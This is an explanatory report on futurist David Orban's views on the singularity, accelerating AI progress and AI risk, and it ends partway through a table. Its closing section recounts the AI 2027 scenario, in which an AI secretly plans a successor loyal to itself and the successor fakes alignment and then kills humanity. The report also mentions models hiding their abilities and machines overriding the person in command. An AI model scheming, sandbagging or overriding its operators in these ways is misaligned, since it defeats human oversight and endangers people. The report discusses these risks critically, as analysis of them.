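# David Orban on AI, the Singularity and the Human Future

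## Who is David Orban, and what did "Something New" argue?

David Orban is a Hungarian-born entrepreneur, investor and futurist who has spent much of his career in Italy. He teaches at Singularity University, a Californian organisation that trains entrepreneurs and managers in fast-moving technologies. He expects artificial intelligence to transform civilization within years, and his short book *Something New: AIs and Us* (2015) explained why to general readers. The book's optimism depends on an assumption about how very intelligent machines would treat people, and Orban has since conceded that the assumption needs much more careful argument than he gave it.

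### Career and transhumanism

Orban was born in Budapest and studied physics at the universities of Milan and Padua, according to his biographical page, *Who is David?*. He founded Questar, an Italian software publisher and distributor, and WideTag, which built infrastructure for networked devices, according to a profile on the blogging site Science 2.0. He later founded Network Society Ventures, an investment firm. It backs very young companies working with decentralized networks, according to *David Orban*, a profile by the speakers' bureau Grupo BCC. His podcasts include *The Context* and *What Is The Question?*, both listed on the book's web page, *Thank You*. Around the end of 2025, he announced in *The Capital Of Capital* that he was joining Al Liwan Group, a financial firm in Abu Dhabi, as Head of Innovation.

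His best-known affiliation, with Singularity University, is older. In a June 2026 interview with the Italian news agency Adnkronos, which he published in full as *We Are About to Colonize the Solar System*, he recalls belonging to the group that designed the university at NASA's research center in California. Peter Diamandis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil founded it in 2008, and Orban has been on the faculty since 2009, according to the Motivational Speakers Agency.

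Kurzweil is a transhumanist, and so is much of Orban's early circle. Transhumanists believe people should be free to use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. Orban briefly chaired their main international organisation, Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. In January 2010 he stood for its board, promising to enlarge the membership (Mormon Transhumanist Association, *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats*, 2010). The same week, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies expected the AI researcher Ben Goertzel to chair the board that year (IEET, 2010), but by June Orban was opening the organisation's summit at Harvard as chairman (Orban, 2010). Natasha Vita-More held the chair from 2011 (Babeș-Bolyai University, *Natasha Vita More*), so Orban's term began in the first half of 2010 and ended no later than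 2011.

Orban has also applied transhumanism to himself in a modest way. About fifteen years ago he implanted a chip in his hand that can open doors and pay for coffee in buildings equipped for it, a gesture he calls theatrical. He told Adnkronos, however, that Singularity University is mainly concerned with business opportunities while transhumanism is a philosophical current, and that neither defines the other.

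### The singularity and the terms around it

The technological singularity is a predicted phase change, caused by self-improving AI, after which the future becomes much harder to foresee. Orban traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Vernor Vinge and to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He told Adnkronos that human programmers now build AI systems, but once the systems can build their own successors, each version will help make the next, and the pace of progress will no longer depend on human engineers alone. He expected AI to reach this threshold "literally in these very months".

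Many popular accounts explain the word "singularity" by comparing it with the singularity inside a black hole. Orban finds this useless because it explains one obscure thing with another. He uses the word to mean a barrier to prediction, because different mechanisms drive events after the change and nobody can be sure which of today's rules will still apply.

The second claim does not follow from the first, because self-improvement alone would not necessarily make everything unpredictable. A spectator cannot foresee the moves of a chess program much stronger than any human player, but can foresee that it will win, because its goal is known. How much anyone could say about the world after the singularity therefore depends heavily on the machines' goals, and Orban's book is weak on that question.

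Orban has not always used "singularity" in the same sense. His page for the book describes it as the moment when AI "could take over". In his *Prefazione* (2024) to the Italian edition of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he presents it as the point at which people connect their brains to the cloud and expand their intelligence a millionfold. On the mailing list of Nexa, a research center in Turin, he based the hypothesis on fundamental limits to our ability to explain artificial general intelligence and, through it, reality. A correspondent found the message cryptic and asked what would separate such an intelligence from the natural kind. The three descriptions involve different events, and a forecast of one is not evidence for the others. The rest of this report uses the definition he gave Adnkronos, which is the clearest.

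Riccardo Campa (2018) criticizes the idea on different grounds in *Il culto della singolarità*, calling it a theoretical cornerstone of transhumanist forecasting and placing it in a long line of attempts to replace traditional religion with a cult compatible with science. This may explain the idea's appeal, but it isn't evidence of whether AI systems will improve themselves.

Three more terms recur. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Orban's older term, "strong" AI, is close to it. In a 2016 interview with the Italian weekly *la Lettura*, available in English from IEET, he used it for a system that can adapt itself to reach general goals, unlike a "restricted" system such as a driverless car's vision software. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. Alignment means making an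 AI reliably pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, reserves the word for steering an AI towards actions favorable to us that it would not take by default. Orban's 2015 book largely assumed that AI would act favorably by default.

### The argument of the book

Hoepli published the Italian edition, *Singolarità*, in the autumn of 2015. The Italian marketing site Ninja Marketing (2015) summarized the book from an advance copy. It opens with an interview in which the computer scientist Gianni Degli Antoni calls for AI that is available to everyone. Orban then covers the history of technology and knowledge, from the use of fire to Galileo and modern science. To survive, he writes, people must observe their surroundings, try to understand them, acquire resources and plan how to reach their goals.

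Nothing in that list of tasks requires a biological brain, which leads to the central question in the book's description, whether human intelligence is unique or someone will replicate it. Orban argues that someone will, drawing on exponential change, which the book presents through Moore's law, Kurzweil's work and S-curves. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. An S-curve describes a single technology that improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Kurzweil argued that a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, so the overall trend continues. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he also argued that the trend itself speeds up. He estimated that the doubling time of computing power fell from about three years early in the twentieth century to about one year by its end. Orban later made a shrinking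 doubling time central to his own claim about AI, the Jolting Technologies Hypothesis.

According to the book's page, the singularity will arrive in 20 to 30 years, which means between 2035 and 2045, counting from 2015. The page also describes it as a moment that many experts consider one of the most promising and most dangerous in human history. By June 2026 Orban expected self-improving AI within months, so his timetable had moved up by at least nine years.

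Orban describes the book's central argument as one about scale rather than dates in *Ten Years Later*, a retrospective he published around the turn of 2025–26. Most discussion in 2015 concerned robots, automation, and which jobs a machine could do better than a person. Orban thought that the individual mind was the wrong unit of comparison and that AI should be understood at the level of civilization, because technology shapes what humanity is as well as serving it. A sufficiently capable AI, he reasoned, would therefore change how societies coordinate, how they produce knowledge, and what people are able to do.

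In 2016, Orban told *la Lettura* that strong AI might run a city, managing energy, schools and regulation together, and forecasting an ageing population or a changing climate in time to respond. It might also explore space as billions of tiny copies, a few million of which could be lost without consequence. Neither system resembles a humanoid robot, and he predicted that people would come to see picturing AI in human form as naïve.

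The framing is a real advance on counting jobs, but it relies on the history of earlier technologies, which can't settle whether a strong AI would join human civilization or displace it. Fire and writing changed humanity profoundly, but they had no aims of their own, so people could absorb them into civilization on human terms, whereas a strong AI, by Orban's own definition, pursues goals.

The book's answer comes in the chapter on AI, where Orban writes, in a passage that Ninja Marketing quotes, that with enough resources, effort and intelligence "there is hope" of making strong AIs friendly and of people being ready to live fruitfully among them. After chapters on networked objects and emotional computing, he goes further, saying that strong AIs will recognise us as valuable, respect our opinions and share our aim of building a rich global civilization. (The review clips the start of that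 sentence, so the original may have expressed a hope rather than a forecast.) Orban then looks ahead to longer lives, cryonics, and a hybrid civilization of humans and AIs that carries on the adventure.

The book drew little criticism that might have tested this. Ninja Marketing's short, friendly review recommends it as a way to open the mind to the pros and cons of AI. *La Lettura* ran its interview before a Turin Book Fair debate named after the book's subtitle. The Goodreads page for a 100-page Kindle edition, from October 2020, shows three ratings and no written reviews. Orban now describes the book as one that "almost no one asked for".

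### Would a more intelligent machine value cooperation?

Orban himself makes the strongest criticism of the book. In the retrospective, he writes that it assumed that sufficiently advanced intelligences "would recognize the value of cooperation, pluralism, and shared goals". This could mean that an AI would value cooperation for its own sake, as many people do, or as a means to its other goals, and the two claims need different arguments.

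The first conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2012 and developed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom treats intelligence as skill at finding means to ends, and final goals as the ends an agent pursues for their own sake. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence could understand exactly why people value pluralism, and predict their behavior from it, without having any goal that pluralism serves. Understanding the world does not by itself determine what an agent will use that understanding for.

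Some philosophers resist this thesis. If there are moral truths, and if anyone who fully grasped them would be moved to act on them, then a sufficiently intelligent AI might converge on decent behavior. Both conditions are controversial, and Orban's book would need both. The thesis is also limited to which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and leaves open which ones developers will produce. An AI trained by people on human writing might well come to value cooperation, but this would be because of its training rather than how intelligent it is.

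Pluralism doesn't require us to welcome a machine with strange goals as one more way of life, because an AI can be very different from us without respecting difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address this in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they would value a future full of weird and wondrous alien civilizations, but they expect superintelligence on the present course to bring about outcomes that are horrifying even by that generous standard. That forecast is a strong claim that goes well beyond orthogonality.

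The second reading is harder to dismiss, because cooperation can be useful whatever one's goals are. Fighting causes losses, and trade brings each side things it could not easily get alone. Two states with nothing in common may keep a treaty for centuries for these reasons. So even an AI indifferent to people might have good reason to deal fairly with them.

The strength of that reason depends on the balance of power. Suppose an AI and humanity both have a use for the same resources, worth 1 in total. If the AI tries to seize them all, it succeeds with probability p and loses c whether or not it succeeds, so the attempt is worth p − c on average. Peace also gives the AI some benefit g that a fight would destroy, such as human labor or knowledge. The AI does better by accepting a share s than by attempting seizure if s + g is greater than p − c. The most that people can keep is therefore about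 1 − p + c + g.

Between rough equals, with p at 0.5, c at 0.2 and g at 0.1, people can keep as much as 0.8 of the total. If the AI becomes far stronger and stops needing human work, so that p is 0.99, c is 0.01 and g is zero, the most people can keep falls to 0.02. Cooperation is still worthwhile in the sense that the AI would accept some deal over a fight, but people would get almost nothing from it. Orban's premise concerns *sufficiently advanced* intelligences, and the argument is weakest for those.

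Paul Jorion (2026), in *Why I wrote Rethinking Intelligence in the Age of Artificial Minds*, tries to save the idea by proposing a covenant between humans and AIs. He points out that human societies have often relied on commitments between parties with different interests and unequal power. This is true, but the stronger party usually had something to lose by breaking the pact, such as tribute, reputation, or the goodwill of allies. Jorion sees this difficulty, and says the decisive question about vastly more capable machines will be whether they "retain reasons to remain benevolent towards us". If there were many AIs of similar strength, they might have some reasons, because each would want the others to keep their agreements, but people would benefit only if those agreements also covered them.

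Orban did not consistently rely on the premise even at the time. In 2016 he told *la Lettura* that the desires and goals of future systems "will depend on how we incentivize and design them" and on the moral principles inside them, which is close to Bostrom's position. He offered no guarantees and called himself "cautiously optimistic". He also proposed a worldwide research program in the science of morality on the scale of Apollo, arguing that engineers were already writing rules of behavior for driverless cars without such a science to consult. There would be little need for this program if intelligence reliably brought good values with it.

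### "Ten Years Later"

The retrospective accompanied the book's release under a license that lets anyone copy, translate or adapt it with attribution. Orban had bought back the rights, and the full text is now free online in English, Italian, Spanish and Hungarian. He thinks the book's focus on civilization has aged well, though not because any particular prediction came true. He did not anticipate that the change would come as a "rolling transformation", spread unevenly across institutions and regions, rather than as a single rupture. That account fits poorly with the sharp before-and-after he described to Adnkronos a few months later, unless the rupture is still ahead.

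He names three omissions. The first is alignment as an operational problem. After ten years of watching algorithms amplify the bad incentives of human institutions, he concluded that alignment is "an engineering, economic, and institutional problem". But a company that profits from outrage and builds software to spread it has chosen a bad aim, and the software may be serving that aim perfectly well. Such cases show that people can give AI the wrong goal. They provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence would keep to any goal people gave it, which was the question the book had assumed away.

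The second omission is political economy, including the concentration of capital, the behavior of platforms, and competition between states. In the retrospective, Orban calls these central to any serious discussion of AI. Yet when Lanzara asked him in the Adnkronos interview who benefits, he answered that the deciding factor is imagination, not capital, because a billionaire's smartphone is no better than anyone else's. He added that spreading the gains widely would depend on political choices, but he gave ownership much less weight than he does in the retrospective.

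The third is empirical grounding. Scaling laws, which link an AI model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, were speculative in 2015 but can now be measured. So can the effects of releasing AI systems to large numbers of users.

Orban declines to call any of these gaps failures. He says the book belongs to a first wave of writing and is valuable as a dated record of what one could reason out from first principles "before the fog lifted". This is a fair defense of the missing measurements but a weaker one of the cooperation premise, because the objection to that premise needed no data and was already in print. It was also easy for Orban to find. The World Transhumanist Association had published the *Transhumanist FAQ* by Bostrom (2003), and Bostrom left its board in the same month that Orban stood for election to it. Another candidate that January was Michael Vassar,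 president of the Singularity Institute, which worked on making advanced AI safe.

Orban says that if he were writing today, he would leave the original unrevised and write a companion volume. It would compare his early intuitions with what has happened since 2022 and treat alignment as a matter of institutional design "rather than a property of models alone". The word "alone" leaves room for the older problem of building an AI that does what it is meant to do, which remains even when good institutions decide what it should aim at and who is accountable for it.

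## Is AI progress speeding up in the way Orban says?

When Orban told Adnkronos in June 2026 that AI was about to start improving itself, he had been arguing for almost seven years that AI progress follows a steeper curve than futurists usually draw. Under what he calls the Jolting Technologies Hypothesis, AI capability grows with increasing acceleration, so its doubling time shrinks. Measurements show faster progress since 2024, at least in programming and mathematics, but a single increase in pace fits them about as well as a doubling time that keeps shrinking. Ordinary exponential growth, whose doubling time is constant, would also pass the mathematical test in Orban's paper.

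### From the rocket to the equation

Orban introduced the idea in *Jolting Technologies* (October 2019), an episode of his podcast *The Context*. A jolt is the rate of change of acceleration, and his example is a rocket with its engines at full power. As the rocket burns propellant, it gets lighter, so the same thrust accelerates it more and more. He argued that some technologies behave the same way and called them "superexponential".

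The rocket illustrates a jolt well but doubling times poorly. If it burns fuel at a steady rate, and we ignore gravity and air resistance, its distance from the launch pad has a positive jolt for the whole burn. But the distance grows by a smaller percentage each second until about five-sixths of the launch mass is gone, so the doubling time lengthens for most of the burn.

Orban gave the idea a mathematical form in a July 2025 paper, also called *Jolting Technologies*. He writes C(t) for capability at time t. Its first derivative, C′, is the rate of improvement; its second, C″, is the acceleration; and its third, C‴, is the jolt. To compare technologies at different levels, he divides the jolt by the capability and calls the result the jolt magnitude, J = C‴/C. He counts a J that stays above zero as quantitative evidence of a "jolting regime".

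Real technologies run short of energy, money and talent, so Orban adds a damping term. If R is current use of a critical resource and Rmax is the maximum sustainable use, the effective jolt is J × (Rmax − R)/Rmax. This is half of J when use reaches half the limit, and zero at the limit. The damping is weaker than it looks, because a zero jolt means constant acceleration. Capability would keep accelerating even with every available chip or watt in use.

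### What a positive jolt proves

Let a stand for the relative growth rate, C′/C. The doubling time is approximately ln 2 divided by a, so it shrinks when a is rising, that is, when a′ > 0. Since C′ = aC, differentiating twice more gives

J = a³ + 3aa′ + a″.

In plain exponential growth a is constant, so the terms containing a′ and a″ vanish and J = a³, which is positive. Moore's law therefore passes the test that Orban designed to pick out something faster than Moore's law. Three simple curves show how little the sign of J reveals:

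| Capability | Growth rate a | Jolt magnitude J | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 2^t | 0.69, constant | about 0.33 | 1, constant |
| C = t³ | 3/t, falling | 6/t³, positive | about 0.26t, lengthening |
| C = 1/(T − t) | 1/(T − t), rising | 6/(T − t)³, positive | (T − t)/2, shrinking towards zero |

All three have a positive jolt, but only 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at the date T, has the shrinking doubling time that the hypothesis describes. The right test is whether a′ > 0, which in practice means measuring the doubling time over successive periods to see whether it shrinks.

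Orban noticed part of this problem. He writes that a positive jolt is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for decreasing doubling times, and he correctly states the condition as a rising growth rate. But in the next paragraph he contradicts this by calling shrinking doubling times "a direct consequence of a positive jolt", a claim to which C = t³ is a counterexample. Nor is a positive jolt necessary at every moment. If the growth rate a is still rising but the rise is slowing sharply, a″ can be negative enough to make J negative.

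The paper does contain the makings of a better test. Orban also defines a dimensionless jolt magnitude, C‴C/(C′C″), though he sets no threshold for it. It equals exactly 1 for any exponential, 1/3 for t³ and 3 for 1/(T − t), so comparing it with 1 would sort all three cases correctly. (Strictly, this comparison checks whether C″/C is rising, which is close to a′ > 0 but not identical.)

Benchmark scores can also mislead because most are capped at 100%. On a standard S-curve, the third derivative is positive below about 21% of the ceiling and again above about 79%, where progress is slowing to a halt. Orban recommends studying the period before saturation, which removes the misleading stretch near the top but leaves the one at the bottom, where a technology that will soon level off looks almost exactly exponential.

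### The simulations and the Nvidia example

The paper has no measurements of real AI systems that could make up for the faulty test. Its section on empirical evidence describes an analysis that "would be performed" on benchmarks such as ImageNet, a long-running test of image recognition. Orban's reported results come from simulations, in which he generated artificial series with exponential, S-shaped and jolting growth and checked whether a detector could find the jolts. The detector combines the relative size of peaks, the pattern of the curve and how long the pattern lasts. At low, medium and high noise, it caught 95%, 92% and 85% of true jolts and raised false alarms on 5%, 8% and 15% of the other series.

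The chance that a detection is real depends on how common jolts are, as well as on those rates. Suppose one series in ten truly jolts. Out of 1,000 very noisy series, the detector would flag 85 of the 100 real jolts and 135 of the 900 others, so only about 39% of its detections would be real. At low noise the figure would be 68%. Nobody knows what share of technologies truly jolt, and estimates of a third derivative from a handful of AI models are noisy.

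Orban concedes that validation with real data "remains essential before drawing definitive conclusions". Elsewhere in the paper he writes that his framework and "empirical explorations" support the hypothesis, but the simulations cannot support it, because he put the jolts into the data himself. He also notes that experts keep moving their forecasts of AGI to earlier dates, and suggests that they had assumed only exponential growth. But forecasters who assumed exponential growth with too long a doubling time would have had to make the same revisions.

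Orban's favorite example from industry involves the same confusion. In *AI 2027*, an April 2025 commentary on the scenario of that name, he cites Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for a millionfold increase in computing power in ten years. Orban writes that merely exponential growth would have given less than a thousandfold increase. But a million is about 2^20, so computing power that doubled every six months would grow a millionfold in ten years with no change in the doubling time. A thousandfold increase over the same period requires a doubling every year, so Orban has only compared a fast exponential with a slow one.

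A figure for the middle of the decade would settle the matter. If Nvidia gained a thousandfold in each half, growth was exponential. If it gained a hundredfold in the first five years and ten-thousandfold in the next five, the doubling time fell from about nine months to four and a half, which would be the jolt Orban describes.

### Are doubling times getting shorter?

Better evidence comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. It tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of software task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In April 2025, Orban wrote that METR's chart showed exponential progress but that he expected the true trend to be faster. By September he had some support. In a Dubai keynote published as *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI and Robots*, he said that two weeks after his paper came out, METR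 had reported that the time horizon's doubling time had fallen from seven months to four.

He was right about the direction. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with more tasks and found doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks explains part of the drop, because the old tasks gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024. The periods also overlap, so METR would have found a shorter average for each later starting date even if the doubling time had fallen only once, from seven months to three at the start of 2024.

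Comparing separate years is fairer. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point. Orban's claim needs a successive fall like this, but each figure is based on very few models. METR's own average for 2024 onwards, even on the old tasks, is shorter than both of Greenblatt's annual figures, which indicates how much the estimates shift as new models arrive.

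How steep the curve looks also depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line with no jolt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take about 2. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR puts GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 60, so models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, and some of the apparent speed-up in those years comes from the scale. The rapid doubling since then is more impressive because models no longer had this advantage.

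Errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete tasks matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum writer ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in these estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons of individual models were much less reliable.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closer to a direct test of the hypothesis than anything in Orban's paper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared eight curves on four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at a finite date T. The researchers fitted each curve to earlier data and scored it mainly on how well it predicted the following six months. One of the measures was the logarithm of METR's time horizon, for which a straight line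 means a constant doubling time and an upward bend means a shrinking one.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Across those three, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. That is a single change of pace, but several continuously accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, and Epoch AI could not determine the exact shape. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a machine-learning test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

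The measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields automatically, which suits them to reinforcement learning, where developers reward a model for successful attempts. The limitation persisted in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

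### A sharp bend in one curve and a slowdown in another

The most dramatic recent sign of acceleration is the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

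A sevenfold change is hard to dismiss, but it is a single bend in the curve and may have an ordinary cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated research all at once. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. It is consistent with *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve includes a good deal of catching up and should flatten.

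Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with reinforcement learning accounting for much of the difference. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also objects to treating loss as a complete measure, though it publishes the equivalent curve for Anthropic. The ECI and a similar index from METR have not shown the bend seen in OpenAI's loss curve. METR researchers suggested in December that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, a hypothesis that Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes as tentative.

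Growth in one of the main inputs to AI has slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Its doubling time lengthened from about four and a half months to nine. AI capability can still accelerate, but more of the acceleration would have to come from methods that use chips more efficiently. Orban's damping term allows for scarce resources, but he never estimates it.

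### How close is self-improvement?

AI itself could develop better methods, and this is the most likely way for Orban's hypothesis to come true. If the growth rate of capability depends on the capability already reached, we can write C′ = kC^p. When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is 2/3, capability grows like t³, and when p is 2, it grows like 1/(T − t), which increases without limit as t approaches T. AI systems that help to build their successors will therefore shorten the doubling time only if p is greater than 1, that is, if each improvement speeds up research more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next one. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham examined whether such feedback could sustain itself in a July 2026 note in METR's *Notes*.

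Orban's June claim about self-improvement and his claim about doubling times could each be true without the other. The evidence for self-improvement was mixed when he made the claim. In May, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR had described a simple model that predicted 99% of AI research would be automated by around 2032.

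The case became much stronger in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

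*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread by a pseudonymous writer, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's also began improving about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Since the industry as a whole has not had two separate speed-ups, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's may be the same shift to reasoning, a year later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so there is some reason to doubt that they explain Anthropic's.

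In August 2026, before METR's assessment came out, AI Futures, the project behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter. Better modeling and evidence had made its forecasters somewhat more confident in them. The project's original model used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would become so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. Any doubt about the shape of METR's trend therefore also applies to that prediction.

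Mowshowitz describes a naive extrapolation in which full self-improvement arrives by late 2027. If it proves right, Orban's June claim will have been about a year early, a small error for a prediction of this kind. But the extrapolation starts from a speed-up at one laboratory, so nostalgebraist's objection applies to it too. Another doubling of Anthropic's pace would be hard to attribute to the late arrival of reasoning models. If the pace instead holds steady through 2027, AI systems might be doing most of the research by then without the doubling time getting any shorter.

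## How does Orban answer fears about AI?

Orban expects AI systems to start building their own successors very soon, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can control them. He treats losing control of a superintelligence as a real possibility, and he takes the danger more seriously than his conference talks suggest. His optimistic arguments work well where people can survive a mistake and correct it, but they do much less to answer the fear of losing control.

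### What he concedes

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's safety team, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, an almost month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive. In a commentary a few days later, Orban wrote that the alignment problem is "scientifically unresolved" in the real world as well as in the story. Developers want a model to obey its users but also to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a bioweapon. He thinks no model can fully satisfy both demands, so developers have to add further layers of control.

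He also rejects the common reassurance that AIs have no goals of their own and do harm only when people misuse them. An AI agent does whatever its task requires, and its training rewards it for finishing. Pursuing goals is therefore part of how it works, whatever one believes about its inner life.

In the story, an AI called Agent 4 secretly plans a successor that will serve Agent 4's goals instead of the company's. Monitors catch it, and an American committee has to decide whether to proceed. In one ending, the committee proceeds, an attempted repair fails, and the successor pretends to be aligned before killing everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, Agent 4 is switched off, engineers build more trustworthy hardware, the United States and China agree to monitor powerful AI worldwide, and humanity survives.

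Orban tells readers to focus less on which ending to believe and more on making the better one likelier. He calls the present an "AI emergency", asks readers to contact their representatives, and urges those with the skills to work on AI safety. Kokotajlo also remains worried. He told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that a handful of AI minds might decide almost everything, and that nobody can yet choose their values because "we haven't solved the alignment problem".

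Orban (2024) also expressed concern in *AI Safety with Francesco Mosconi*, an episode of his podcast. He interviewed Mosconi, a member of Anthropic's safety team, and was the more worried of the two for much of the conversation. He got Mosconi to confirm that testers cannot find everything a model can do. He asked how anyone in Mosconi's job could demand "six months, six years, or 600 years more" when investors wanted a release. He also asked whether future models might hide their abilities, and said he didn't think it was too early to regulate.

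### Survival "with us, or in any form"

In his commentary on *AI 2027*, Orban also expresses a hope that fits awkwardly with these concessions. He writes that humanity's survival is "paramount", and that as a father and grandfather he wants life to continue. But species last about a million years, so he asks what the end game is. He answers that he wants values such as curiosity, feeling, knowledge and awe to survive "with us, or in any form".

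The two statements are compatible if he means them for different timescales. On that reading, human survival comes first, but in the very long run, when humans may have changed beyond recognition anyway, he would be glad for some other kind of descendant to carry on. The adventure he describes does have people traveling with conscious AIs. But taken literally, "in any form" also covers AIs that carry on after killing us. If human survival is paramount, that would be a catastrophe however curious the AIs were.

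In *Radio Interview About The Technological Singularity*, a conversation on Hungarian radio, Orban asked whether we should count a future life form as human if it accepts the name. By that definition, humanity could survive without any biological people, and the important question would be whether people had chosen the change or had it forced on them.

It would also be hard to know whether the values had survived. Feeling and awe need a conscious mind, and Orban says that today's AI isn't conscious and that we cannot know a system's inner state. Machines throughout the galaxy might describe awe fluently without any of them feeling it. A misaligned AI might not even describe it, and the one in the story pursues data centers and energy.

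### Dumb machines and smart ones

In his Dubai keynote of September 2025, Orban said our most dangerous enemies are dumb machines. Road accidents kill a million people a year, and he expects self-driving cars to stop this. An ordinary airliner will fly into a mountain if a suicidal pilot steers it there, but a smarter one could reject the command. Some people distrust AI because it is imperfect. He replies that it only has to be better than a human by a large enough margin, and if 5% isn't enough, engineers should make it ten times better.

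This is a strong case for AI drivers. Every year without them means more deaths, and it makes little sense to require them to be perfect when nobody requires that of human drivers. An average accident rate is also a sensible measure for cars, because one crash rarely causes the next. It is a poorer measure for an AI that runs as thousands of identical copies, because they share the same flaws and may fail together.

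The airliner is a more awkward example. Orban imagines it telling the pilot, "Sorry, I don't want to die". We approve because the plane's wishes happen to match the passengers'. But safety researchers worry about machines that override the person in command to preserve themselves. A plane with the same intelligence and different wishes could refuse to land. An autopilot that would not fly into terrain could prevent the crash without any wish to live.

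Orban has come close to this objection himself. In the 2016 interview available from IEET, he praised driverless cars for taking passengers to their destination but not "at any cost", since they stop at red lights. He also suggested to Mosconi that an AI might seek power not for itself but to deliver what a user had asked for in good faith. A more capable AI would be better at getting that power, so intelligence makes a badly chosen or badly learned goal more dangerous, even though it removes the dangers that come from incompetence.

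### The optimist who is wrong

When Roberta Lanzara of Adnkronos told Orban that his view was very optimistic, he answered that we might as well be optimists, because an optimist who is right makes things better for everyone and a pessimist who is right makes them worse. He added that optimism is partly self-fulfilling, because people who believe in a goal take the risks needed to reach it, while people who never try confirm their own doubts.

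There is good sense in this. People who are certain that nothing can be done about AI risk will not work on it, and a field full of fatalists would be unlikely to solve alignment. But Orban mentions only the people who turn out to be right, and the full set of cases looks like this:

| | AI turns out to be safe | AI turns out to be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimist presses ahead** | Right: everyone gains | Wrong: the harm may be irreversible |
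| **Pessimist holds back** | Wrong: the gains come late or never | Right: people avoid or reduce the harm |

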